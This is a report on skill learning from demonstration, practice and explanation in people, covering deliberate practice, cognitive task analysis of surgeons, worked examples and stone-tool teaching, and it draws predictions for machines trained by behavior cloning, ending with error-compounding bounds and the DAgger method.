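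In one experiment, two groups of 30 students watched 60 performances, ranging from expert to beginner. One group learned the quality of each performance before watching it, and the other learned it afterward. A third group read a newspaper or magazine instead. Both groups of watchers kept the rhythm better than the readers ten minutes later and the next day, and the students who knew the quality in advance did best. A second experiment, with 60 people, again found an advantage in the accuracy of the total time soon after watching, but the advantage was no longer clear a day later.

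Knowing a demonstration's quality in advance probably helps because beginners are bad at judging what they see. Andrieux and Proteau cite research in which experienced basketball players, coaches and sports journalists could tell sooner and more accurately than novices whether a free throw would go in. A beginner who doesn't recognize a mistake may copy it, just as a machine trained by behavior cloning would.

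The choice of model may matter less in school. *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* reports moderate evidence that students learn about as much from watching videos of themselves as from watching an expert. But those videos also give students feedback on their own attempts, so this result does not show that a beginner's demonstration is as good as an expert's.

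### Practice over years

In the reaching studies, people watched 60 to 200 reaches, and researchers mostly tested them the same day. These people were also adjusting a movement they had made since infancy, whereas a concert violinist has spent years building a skill from almost nothing. No experimenter could randomly assign children to practice for that long, so researchers compare people who have practiced for different amounts of time, which gives weaker evidence about cause and effect.

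In the best-known comparison, a 1993 study, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues found that the best violinists at a music academy had spent more time practicing alone than less accomplished ones. The most accomplished musicians reported an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, a number the writer Malcolm Gladwell later popularized as a requirement for expertise. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) rejects the idea of a magic number and mentions an estimate of about 25,000 hours for winners of international piano competitions.

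They also stress that not every hour counts as deliberate practice. It has to meet four conditions:

1. A qualified teacher trains the learner individually and chooses what to improve next.
2. The learner can form a clear idea of the goal, such as how a passage of music should sound.
3. The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
4. The learner can try again, changing the attempt each time to get closer to the goal.

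A violinist compares the sound of a passage with the sound she intended, works on the difference, and plays the passage for her teacher at the next lesson. Ericsson and Harwell call self-directed work of this kind "purposeful practice" and simply doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends, "naïve practice." Deliberate practice combines attempts, feedback and a teacher's explanations, so even an exact count of practice hours could not show how much each contributed.

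In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice and performance. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected results. Practice accounted for 14% of the variance in performance between people overall. The share was 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

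Ericsson and Harwell objected that many of these studies counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as competitions and general experience. After they excluded studies that did not meet their criteria, which allowed purposeful as well as deliberate practice, their estimate was 29%. Correcting for imprecise measurements raised it to 61%, but this higher figure depends heavily on how unreliable they assumed the measurements were.

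Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had changed the definition of deliberate practice. He had sometimes written that performers could design it for themselves, and at other times that a teacher had to. In an earlier response he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own and others he had cited as support. This is a serious objection, because a theory becomes hard to test if studies count as evidence only when their results support it. Ericsson could still be right that an hour on a teacher's exercise improves performance more than an hour of ordinary play, but testing that would require measuring the quality of practice as well as the hours.

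In music, the two sides of the debate over deliberate practice give similar estimates of how much practice matters. *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement* (Platz, Kopiez and colleagues, 2014) combined 13 studies with 788 people and found a correlation of 0.61 between practice and performance after correcting for unreliable measurements, which corresponds to about 37% of the variance. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) put the corrected figure at about a third for both music and chess. On either estimate, most of the difference in performance between musicians comes from something other than hours of practice.

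Practice can greatly improve each person's skill even when it explains only a low percentage of the differences between people. In another of Ericsson's studies, a college student went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If everyone practiced for the same number of hours, those hours could not explain any of the differences between them, however much they all improved. This may be partly why practice accounted for only 1% of the variance among elite athletes, nearly all of whom have trained for years.

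People also vary greatly in how much practice they need. In a study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Some of that range may come from faulty memories, and the quality of the practice also varied. Such studies do not show that practice caused all of the improvement associated with it, because people who improve quickly may enjoy practicing more or get better teachers.

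The 1% figure for professions could mean that practice barely matters at work, but it could also reflect slow feedback. Many professionals do not find out quickly whether a decision was right, and Kahneman and Klein consider quick, clear feedback necessary for skilled intuition. Ericsson and Harwell would call simply doing the job naïve practice. An employer's records may therefore cover 20 years of someone's decisions without showing any improvement.

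### Feedback that makes people worse

Ericsson and his colleagues emphasized immediate feedback on the basis of a century of laboratory studies of learning. But feedback does not always help. In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves.

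In 2020 Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie combined 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. The benefit varied widely and depended substantially on how much information the feedback contained. It was larger for cognitive and physical skills than for motivation or behavior.

These findings may help explain why Beane's surgical residents benefited little from all the correction they received. Public criticism gave them a reason to think about how they looked to others in the operating room instead of about the operation.

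## Studies of what experts can explain and what explanation adds

An instructor who corrects a learner can also explain why the correction is right, if they can put the reason into words. To find out how much experts leave out, researchers compare an expert's ordinary explanation with a fuller list of what the task requires. They usually compile that list through cognitive task analysis, which consists of structured interviews and observation meant to identify the decisions and cues experts rely on.

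### How interviewers question an expert

Cognitive task analysis has many versions. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* mentions observation, thinking aloud, interviews that use probe questions to prompt recall, and reviews of critical incidents. Commoncog's *an easier method for extracting tacit knowledge* describes a simplified version with four steps:

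1. The expert breaks the task into a few parts and says which demand the most thought.
2. The interviewer goes through the demanding parts and asks for real examples of skill, such as a cue that a novice would have missed.
3. The expert works through a realistic case while the interviewer asks what stands out and what to do next.
4. After several such interviews, the interviewer combines the answers in a table of difficult judgments.

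*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used cognitive task analysis to find out how math teachers respond to a child's mistake. Teachers rewrote novice tutors' replies to children in first to fifth grade and discussed the changes every week with a researcher, who asked what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. Two teachers helped develop a framework this way, and two others checked it. In the framework, a tutor infers the type of error (such as a guess or a careless slip), picks a strategy (such as giving a hint), and identifies the purpose of that strategy, choosing from a list of options at each step.

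The method can produce a lot of detail. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* reports that interviews with nine experts, prompted by video clips, identified 137 mental processes in heart bypass surgery, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. The results depend on the interviewer. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* notes that interviewing skill is itself largely implicit, so the researchers had to analyze an expert interviewer's transcripts to learn how that person worked.

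### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to residents who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. An interviewer then reviewed the recordings, questioned the surgeons about their thinking, and used their answers to list 26 essential steps and the main decisions. The article gives both 14 and 16 as the number of decisions, but its percentages fit 16 better.

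| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Their department regarded all three surgeons as outstanding teachers, but none described even half of the decisions, which included how hard to push the scope without causing harm.

Experts also left out a lot when they taught or described emergency procedures. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts who taught a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. On average, they omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports that surgeons who described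 an emergency shunt procedure without aids omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues go too far when they explain the omissions by saying that experts have "literally lost access" to knowledge that has become automatic. Their lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who could evidently state much of what they had left out once someone asked the right question. In the cricothyrotomy study, questioning raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore what Collins calls relational.

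Some omissions may also have been reasonable. A surgeon doesn't need to describe an action the resident can see, and might not mention how to choose a tool for removing polyps if the patient has none. Sullivan and colleagues filmed each surgeon only once, and they acknowledge that a harder case might have prompted more explanation. Even so, a resident who heard only these explanations would not have known about many of the decisions.

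### When expertise gets in the way of explaining

Experts can also misjudge what a beginner needs to hear. Students often find algebra story problems easier than equations, because they can solve them informally. But when the education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino studied 48 trainee teachers in 2003, those with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. Nathan and Petrosino called this kind of misjudgment the expert blind spot. A teacher who has it may explain equations well but introduce them too early.

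Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, argue that the blind spot makes experts skip steps when they write out their reasoning alone. They compared 20 pieces of reasoning about fiction that an expert wrote alone with 20 drawn from the same expert's conversations with a questioner. Three language models rated the conversational reasoning as much more natural (4.80 against 1.30 on average) but not significantly more complete, and they rated the solo writing as containing more information. Zou and Xu were themselves the questioner and the expert, and a conversation is likely to sound more natural than an essay anyway, so their experiment is only weak evidence that questioning an expert recovers missing steps.

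Describing a skill can also temporarily disrupt it. In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had golfers practice a putt until they reached a set standard, then spend five minutes either describing their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts to reach the standard again as those who had not. The less skilled golfers showed no disruption. This fits Polanyi's claim that attending to the particulars of a skill disrupts it, though it doesn't show that the golfers' descriptions were inaccurate.

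### How learners use worked examples

Learners seem to benefit when teachers fill the gaps in experts' explanations. According to Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, people consistently learn more from courses based on cognitive task analysis than from experts' unaided explanations. But they point out that the courses in earlier studies also differed in how they presented the material, so the extra content may not account for all of the benefit.

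A worked example is a problem shown with each step of its solution. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples with students who spent the time solving problems. Those who studied examples were faster and made fewer errors on similar problems, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. Sweller argues that a beginner who has to search for a solution has little attention left for learning how it works.

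Worked examples help less as the learner improves. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and two colleagues followed trade apprentices learning to program industrial controllers. Beginners did better with worked examples, but with more training the advantage disappeared, and then the apprentices who practiced solving problems did better. By then the apprentices knew the steps, so rereading them took time and attention they could have spent on practice. This agrees with the Dreyfus brothers' warning that an aid useful at one stage can hold a learner back at the next.

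A worked example shows the steps that an expert would normally do silently, but it doesn't always give reasons for them. Without reasons, it is a detailed demonstration, and students have to work out the reasons themselves. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded physics students talking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had explained the examples to themselves more often, working out when each step applied and connecting the steps to principles in the textbook. But the comparison involved only a handful of students, and those who understood more to begin with may have had more to say.

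In an experiment published in 1994, Chi and colleagues asked fourteen eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and by 22 among those who reread. So learners can supply some missing explanations themselves, at least when a text gives them facts and principles to work with. It is less clear that they could do this from a record of an expert's actions alone.

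### Learning to make stone tools

Explanation helps people learn a manual skill as well as school subjects. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 184 people who learned to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. Each person had five minutes to learn and then made as many good flakes as they could from a fresh piece.

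The researchers randomly assigned people to five ways of learning:

- **Reverse engineering:** learners saw only the tutor's finished flakes.
- **Imitation:** learners also watched the tutor at work.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could also slow down, turn to give the learner a better view, and adjust the learner's grip.
- **Gestural teaching:** tutor and learner could also communicate by gesture.
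- **Verbal teaching:** they could also talk.

Learners in every group had their own stone to practice on. The table gives the estimates for the first learner after a trained tutor:

| Way of learning | Total quality of flakes | Usable share of flakes | Chance of a usable flake per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
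| Gestural teaching | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Watching a tutor added little to what learners gained from practice. The tutor's strikes were fast, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that a learner who only watched could easily miss the exact point of impact or the angle of the stone. With basic teaching, which involved no talking, the usable share of flakes rose from 58% to 72%. Talking further improved the total quality of the flakes and the chance that a strike would work.

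These gains did not come from explanation alone, because tutors who could talk could also correct learners and answer questions. Tutors in the teaching groups also earned more if their learners did well, while those in the imitation group earned more for their own flakes. The learning period was very short, and Morgan and colleagues accept that the groups might have converged with more time.

Each learner then taught the next, in chains of up to ten people. The benefit of verbal teaching shrank along the chain, and by the fifth person performance was similar in all the groups. Learners kept passing on advice about the edge of the stone but soon stopped passing on advice about its angle. Probably few of them understood the angle well enough to teach it after five minutes of practice.

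Words seem to work best alongside other kinds of teaching. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people taught by speech alone made stone tools less well than people taught by gesture alone or by both. Morgan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a more advanced type of tool. People who heard spoken instructions copied the instructor's technique more accurately than people taught by gesture, but they lacked the skill to carry it out effectively, apparently because they had not practiced enough.

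### Extracting what tutors know from what they write

If experts leave things out of their explanations, others may be able to infer them from what the experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using tutoring conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 320 conversations that ended with a child's mistake, each with the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking and set it out as decisions a teacher makes before replying.

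The resulting guide told the tutor, in eight steps, to identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with encouragement. The researchers compared it with the teachers' own three-step framework and with two other guides by GPT-4o. The model wrote one of these without seeing any conversations and extracted the other from the conversations, with a limit of three steps.

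In one test, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes and graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In another test, 456 people with no experience tutoring math each replied to five mistakes after seeing the same three examples of expert replies. Some also got a guide and explanations of how the expert replies followed its steps. GPT-4o graded the novices' replies for usefulness and caring.

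| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over no guide | How far novices fell short of experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Teachers' own framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Extracted from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Extracted from conversations, no limit on steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide did best in both tests. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, while those who saw only the example replies scored 0.84 points below the experts. The teachers' own framework helped GPT-4o, but it did not clearly help the novices in a regression that controlled for their backgrounds.

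However, the eight-step guide improved on the teachers' framework mainly by making replies more caring. Neither the novices' replies nor GPT-4o's were significantly more useful with the guide than with the framework. The guide's first step was to acknowledge the student's effort, which is easy to do, and about 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Good try." The teachers' framework included encouragement only as one of many options. Wang and colleagues had also asked the teachers to make the replies "more useful and caring," so the teachers may have seen caring as part of the assignment rather than a decision they needed to explain.

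Cho and colleagues' results support the conclusion that experts' behavior can reveal something their explanations leave out or barely mention. One expert's reply began "Great try! Let's try to draw a picture," and a reader can learn from it to start with encouragement even if the teacher never listed that as a step. Researchers had shown the same for judgments decades earlier, when Goldberg's formulas recovered much of clinicians' diagnostic method from their diagnoses alone. Cho and colleagues say their results reaffirm Polanyi's view that we know more than we can tell, but the results don't show that the teachers were unable to describe their use of encouragement, since it was on their menu.

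Cho and colleagues also tested two sets of general teaching tips from college websites. Overall, replies based on these tips scored about as well as those based on the eight-step guide. Replies based on the guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, but no higher on caring. The expert conversations therefore seem to have taught the model something about responding to math mistakes beyond politeness. The novices' original replies probably helped, because they showed the model what the experts had changed. In this report's terms, the conversations contained feedback as well as demonstrations.

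The grading deserves some caution because GPT-4o extracted the guide, wrote the replies in the first test, and scored them. Other language models gave broadly similar results, except for one weaker model, which did not benefit from the guides it had extracted. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in much the same order as GPT-4o, but they agreed with it less about usefulness (a correlation of 0.54) than about caring (0.79). No children took part, so it is unknown which replies would have taught them more math.

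### Knowing how and knowing when

Explanation can help someone perform a skill and recognize when it applies. The eight-step guide mostly helps with performing the skill, because it recommends the same sequence for every mistake. The teachers' framework focuses on choosing a response that suits the error. A child who made a careless slip may not need the concept explained, and one who guessed may need more than a hint.

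Wang and colleagues tested how much that choice matters. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote replies without guidance, with an expert teacher's choices for each mistake, with its own choices from the same menus, or with random choices. Teachers rated each reply against the novice tutor's original from −2 to 2, with positive scores favoring the new reply. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 without guidance, 0.83 with the teacher's choices and 0.26 with random ones. The strategies therefore improved replies when they fitted the mistake, but made them worse than no guidance when picked at random. GPT-4 scored 0.84 with its own choices, which suggests it could already judge when many of the strategies applied but did better when it had to choose one before replying.

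An explanation that helps with one task may help little with another. In 2001 Pamela Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts gave more abstract and less concrete instructions than the beginners did. Novices taught by beginners did better on the circuit they had learned, but those taught by experts did better on a different circuit. The abstract explanations apparently made the first task harder but helped novices recognize what carried over to the second.

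Chi's successful physics students had gained much the same kind of knowledge on their own by working out when each step of a solution applied. A resident watching a colonoscopy can see the surgeon stop pushing the scope, but also needs to know what made it unsafe to continue. The surgeons often left such decisions out when they taught, even though they could describe many of them when interviewed.

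## Predictions for a machine that copies expert behavior

A machine trained by behavior cloning has to learn when to stop pushing the scope from recorded situations and actions alone, because it can't interview the surgeon. Several people who studied human skill also wrote about what such a machine could learn, and some of their claims are specific enough that an experiment could refute them.

### Skill without rules

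The Dreyfus brothers argued against expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Critics replied that nobody had any other explanation of how a brain or a machine could produce skilled behavior. In *Mind over Machine*, the brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, each paired with a response that had worked. Hubert Dreyfus (1992) admits in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that this first answer was unconvincing.

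To train a neural network, the designer supplies pairs of situations and correct responses, and training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until it gives those responses. Hubert Dreyfus describes NETtalk, a network that learned to read printed text aloud. For each string of seven characters, the trainers supplied the correct pronunciation of the middle letter. The output began as noise, but after many hours of training it was easy for a native speaker to understand. Researchers then examined versions that had started from different random connection strengths, and found no consistent set of features that the versions relied on. Dreyfus took this as support for his view that skilled performance doesn't require a theory of the task, but the support is weak because the researchers may have missed features that a better method would find.

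### How a network treats a new case

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus expected neural networks to go wrong in new situations. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* compares the problem to intelligence tests that ask for the next item in a sequence. After 2, 4, 8, for example, most people answer 16, but 14 also fits a rule (add 2, then 4, then 6). People agree because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable, which a network may not share. In an account of Hubert Dreyfus's work, Brey (2001) asks whether someone who has only eaten apples indoors can conclude that apples are edible outdoors.

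In the brothers' best-known example, the US Army supposedly trained a network to distinguish photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network succeeded even on photographs held back from training, but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Hubert Dreyfus tells this as fact, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) call it a legend in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. The story is therefore only an illustration of the problem, not evidence of it.

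Dreyfus and Dreyfus also argue that two networks can agree on every training case and respond completely differently to new ones, because even tens of thousands of cases don't determine the values of so many connection strengths. Human experts tend to agree even though they have learned from different cases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute this to beginners' lessons, which give learners similar concepts before they come to rely on experience. They propose that a network should likewise learn a beginner's concepts before it learns from cases. They see no obvious theoretical reason why it could not then become an expert in an isolated field such as chess.

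The Dreyfus brothers were more pessimistic about everyday life, where they thought a network would need human desires, emotions and something like a human body to generalize as people do. Brey points out that people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still think abstractly. A body may be necessary to acquire that ability, but the brothers did not show that it is.

Hubert Dreyfus made another objection that applies directly to behavior cloning. When a network learns from examples, the intelligence comes from the person who decides which examples are good. The network can't recognize when its training no longer fits the world, and sometimes the trainer doesn't know the new answer. Dreyfus gives the example of the 1973 energy crisis, when decisions that had worked for years may have become wrong.

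He thought reinforcement learning was a small step in the right direction, because it needs feedback from the world but not a teacher who knows the correct action. He described a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But someone still has to define success. This is easy in backgammon, but he thought there was no simple, objective way to do it for most of human life.

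### Golf swings and love letters

Harry Collins asked which actions remain the same action when someone repeats the behavior exactly. *The Shape of Actions* (Collins and Kusch, 1999) distinguishes two types. The form of a "mimeomorphic" action, such as a golf swing, does not vary with the social context, while people expect the form of a "polimorphic" action, such as writing a love letter, to vary with it. A word-for-word copy of a letter that charmed one person may insult another. Collins and Kusch hold that machines can mimic mimeomorphic actions.

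Driving includes both types. DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, classes shifting gears as mimeomorphic and merging into traffic as polimorphic. It reports Collins's view that drivers in Britain and North America rely on others to follow the rules and are furious when they don't, while drivers in China and India expect the unexpected and stay calm. A Chinese driver replied on the blog that bad driving upsets them all the time. Collins may be wrong about drivers' tempers, but merging, like cycling in traffic, depends on knowing what other drivers expect.

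Collins, quoted in the blog, writes that copying the visible behavior is unlikely to reproduce a polimorphic action, because the right behavior changes with the context. *Ways of Going On*, which applies the distinction to medicine, makes the stronger claim that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions. It adds that machines also cannot perform some mimeomorphic actions, but only because those actions are physically complicated. So if a robot fails to tie a surgical knot, that is not evidence that the task depends on social context.

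The argument works best against a machine that replays fixed behavior, but behavior cloning learns which action goes with which situation. If the record included hundreds of love letters, along with what each writer knew about the reader, a clone could learn to vary its letters too. It would have trouble if the record left out the relationship between writer and reader, or if the customs differed from any in the record.

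### What a network can hold, and who checks it

Cheng extends the argument about expert systems to language models. A list of human-readable rules that captured everything a language model can do would be an expert system. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that a network holds knowledge that no list of rules can. But as with the butcher's skill, the failure of the rules engineers wrote doesn't show that no description could succeed.

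Cheng also compares training a language model to an apprenticeship, in which the model's output is the apprentice's attempt and the training loss is the master saying "Wrong." The comparison is misleading for behavior cloning, because a master can correct work that the apprentice has already partly spoiled, while the loss is computed only on situations that the expert reached. Cheng may be right that a network can hold tacit knowledge, but this doesn't show that an expert's record contains enough of it for a network to learn.

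Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, apply the Dreyfus model to people who work with AI. They accept that AI now lets novices produce work that used to require an expert. They argue that human expertise is becoming the ability to direct and check work that people may not be able to do themselves.

The main example is an accountant, referred to as Maya, who had worked in restaurant accounting for 15 years. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code. She noticed when it returned figures for a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for, because she knew the business and could check the results against her own records. ChatGPT couldn't detect that her company's database needed a different approach. Another accounting professional, whom she met through a WhatsApp group,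 showed her how he had structured his data. Maya's story comes from one writer's consulting work, so it doesn't show how often such projects go this way.

Rousse and Scapini argue that checking someone else's work, like handling a new situation, takes judgment and not just intuition. They also hold that AI systems cannot teach people which projects are worth doing or how to take responsibility for mistakes. The claim about responsibility is partly about who ought to answer for the work, so no performance test could settle it. But an experiment could show whether a machine that copies routine work well also copies judgment. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs in which people become experts. If so, there will eventually be fewer new experts to copy.

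### Seven predictions

None of these writers set out to predict the results of behavior cloning in particular. The predictions below combine their claims with research on human learners. Predictions marked "claim" are close to something an author has said about machines, and those marked "inference" follow from the writers' work or from studies of people.

1. A clone will copy routine responses in common situations well. In familiar situations experts do what normally works, so the record contains many similar situations with similar actions. (Inference from the Dreyfus model.)
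2. It will copy recovery from error poorly. Experts seldom make a beginner's mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from them. (Inference from Beane's surgical trainees, who studied videos of flawless operations.)
3. It will copy responses to unrecorded cues poorly, however many demonstrations it has. If two situations look identical in the record but the expert felt a difference, the clone has no way to tell them apart. (Inference. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, make the related claim that any single kind of recording captures only part of what an expert does.)
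4. It will copy judgment of what matters only as far as the recorded cases vary. If every photograph of a tank is sunny, nothing in the record shows whether the tank or the sunshine matters. (Claim by the Dreyfus brothers, who doubted that even varied cases would be enough.)
5. It will copy socially dependent actions only in settings like the recorded ones. The right action depends on local customs and relationships, and a record from one place doesn't show how they differ elsewhere. (Claim by Collins, who put it more strongly.)
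6. It will not copy deliberation unless the record includes the expert's reasoning or the machine gets practice of its own. As with the grandmaster's moves, the record shows the choice but not the thinking behind it. (Inference. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that similar actions can come from different reasoning, but offers no data.)
7. It will not exceed its demonstrators without feedback on results, except by averaging out their inconsistencies, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians. The record doesn't show whether another action would have worked better. (Inference from Hubert Dreyfus's claim that the trainer supplies the intelligence.)

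Some of these predictions are easy to test. Researchers could train a clone only on flawless runs, push it off course, and see whether it recovers as well as the expert does. They could also hide from the clone a cue the expert used and check whether more data lets it match the expert. They would have to make sure nothing else in the record reveals the cue. The forces a driver feels in a lane change, for example, depend largely on speed and steering, which a log may contain.

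Judgment is harder to test, because a clone can make the right choice for the wrong reason. Hubert Dreyfus imagines a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter with a lower average than the player he replaces. The substitute hits better in day games but worse against left-handed pitchers, and this is a day game with a left-handed pitcher. A clone could match a season of such decisions while relying on a fact the manager ignored. Researchers would notice only in games where that fact and the manager's reason favored different batters.

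### Where the theories disagree

Chunking theory gives more reason than the Dreyfus model to expect a clone to handle new situations. If experts choose actions by recognizing small, recurring patterns, a clone that has learned those patterns should cope fairly well when they appear in a new combination.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus criticized a related idea of Simon's, that experts remember tens of thousands of cases and use the most similar ones as a guide. As with chunks, they asked how to choose when similar cases call for different actions. They also objected that someone would have to define what counts as similar. Training a network settles both questions, but not necessarily as an expert would. Researchers could test the two views by giving a clone familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. If it did nearly as well as usual, that would favor chunking theory, while a large drop in performance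 would favor the Dreyfus brothers' view.

Under chunking theory, a clone that only recognizes patterns should fall short even in routine play, since chess experts, in Gobet's view, search ahead in ordinary positions too. Under the Dreyfus model, it should fall short mainly in unusual or important positions. But the difference may be hard to detect, because the recorded moves already reflect the players' search, and a clone might learn some of the results of that search as patterns.

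Collins's prediction depends less on how experts think. A clone that conversed well in a society absent from its training data would count against it, but one that played chess perfectly would not, since the rules of chess are the same everywhere.

### More demonstrations than anyone could watch

A machine can study far more demonstrations than any person, and this is the best reason to doubt that research on people applies to it. Even Beane's most persistent resident watched his recording about 200 times. A person who watched one game every ten minutes, day and night, would need over 200 years to see all 12 million games in the study of thinking time in online chess.

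A collection that large is likely to include many blunders, recoveries, and positions that one player might never meet. This casts doubt on the predictions that depend on something being rare in the record, such as an expert's mistakes or an unfamiliar social setting. It matters less for predictions about cues nobody recorded and reasons nobody wrote down. The added demonstrations also have to be varied, because another million smooth drives along the same road would teach a clone little about skids.

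Hubert Dreyfus was pessimistic partly because of scale. He reasoned that to learn what matters in each situation, a machine would have to gather statistics on combinations of features, whose number grows exponentially. He thought the brain, with its hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, could store far more statistical information than any foreseeable computer, so he considered substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Rousse and Scapini, who defend the Dreyfus model, now begin their article with AI systems that predict protein structures, draft legal documents and write software. Not all of these systems learned by imitation alone, but they suggest that larger computers could overcome more of the obstacle than Dreyfus expected.

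Research on people can also make imitation look easier than it is for a machine, because people bring earlier experience to whatever they watch. Medical residents, for example, know a lot about the body before they watch their first operation. A clone that starts from random connection strengths can learn only from the demonstrations, so it may learn much less than a person would from the same few examples.

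## Mathematical results on copying an expert

A clone that has learned an expert's routine almost perfectly can still perform badly, because one mistake may put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated. Errors can then compound, and the damage depends on how long the task is and whether the clone can get back on course.

### How small slips add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a clone that is still on the expert's course has a 1% chance of slipping at each one. Suppose also that a clone that slips never gets back, because nothing in the record shows how. The chance that it is still on course after step $t$ is $0.99^t$. Adding up the chances of being off course at each step gives

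$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

This clone therefore spends about 37 steps off course on average. A clone that recovers at once is off course only when it slips, which averages 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. Both clones would get the same score on recordings of the expert, because each matches the expert 99% of the time and the recordings include no steps that follow a slip.

| Steps in the task | Chance of a slip per step | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, instant recovery |
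|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 1% | 114 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.02 |

When slips are rare, doubling the length of the task quadruples the time off course. There are twice as many chances to slip, and each slip spoils about twice as many of the remaining steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the clone's average error rate in situations the expert reached, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

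$$\text{clone's cost} \;\le\; \text{expert's cost} + T^2\varepsilon$$

The clone can slip at each of the task's $T$ steps with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, and each slip can lead to at most $T$ bad steps. Multiplying these gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the number of extra bad steps does grow with the square of the task's length. The bound is informative only when slips are rare. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, it allows 100 bad steps, which is the entire task.

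### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The second of those papers introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the machine learns from the record by behavior cloning.
2. The machine performs the task, and a recorder stores the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
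4. The machine retrains on everything collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

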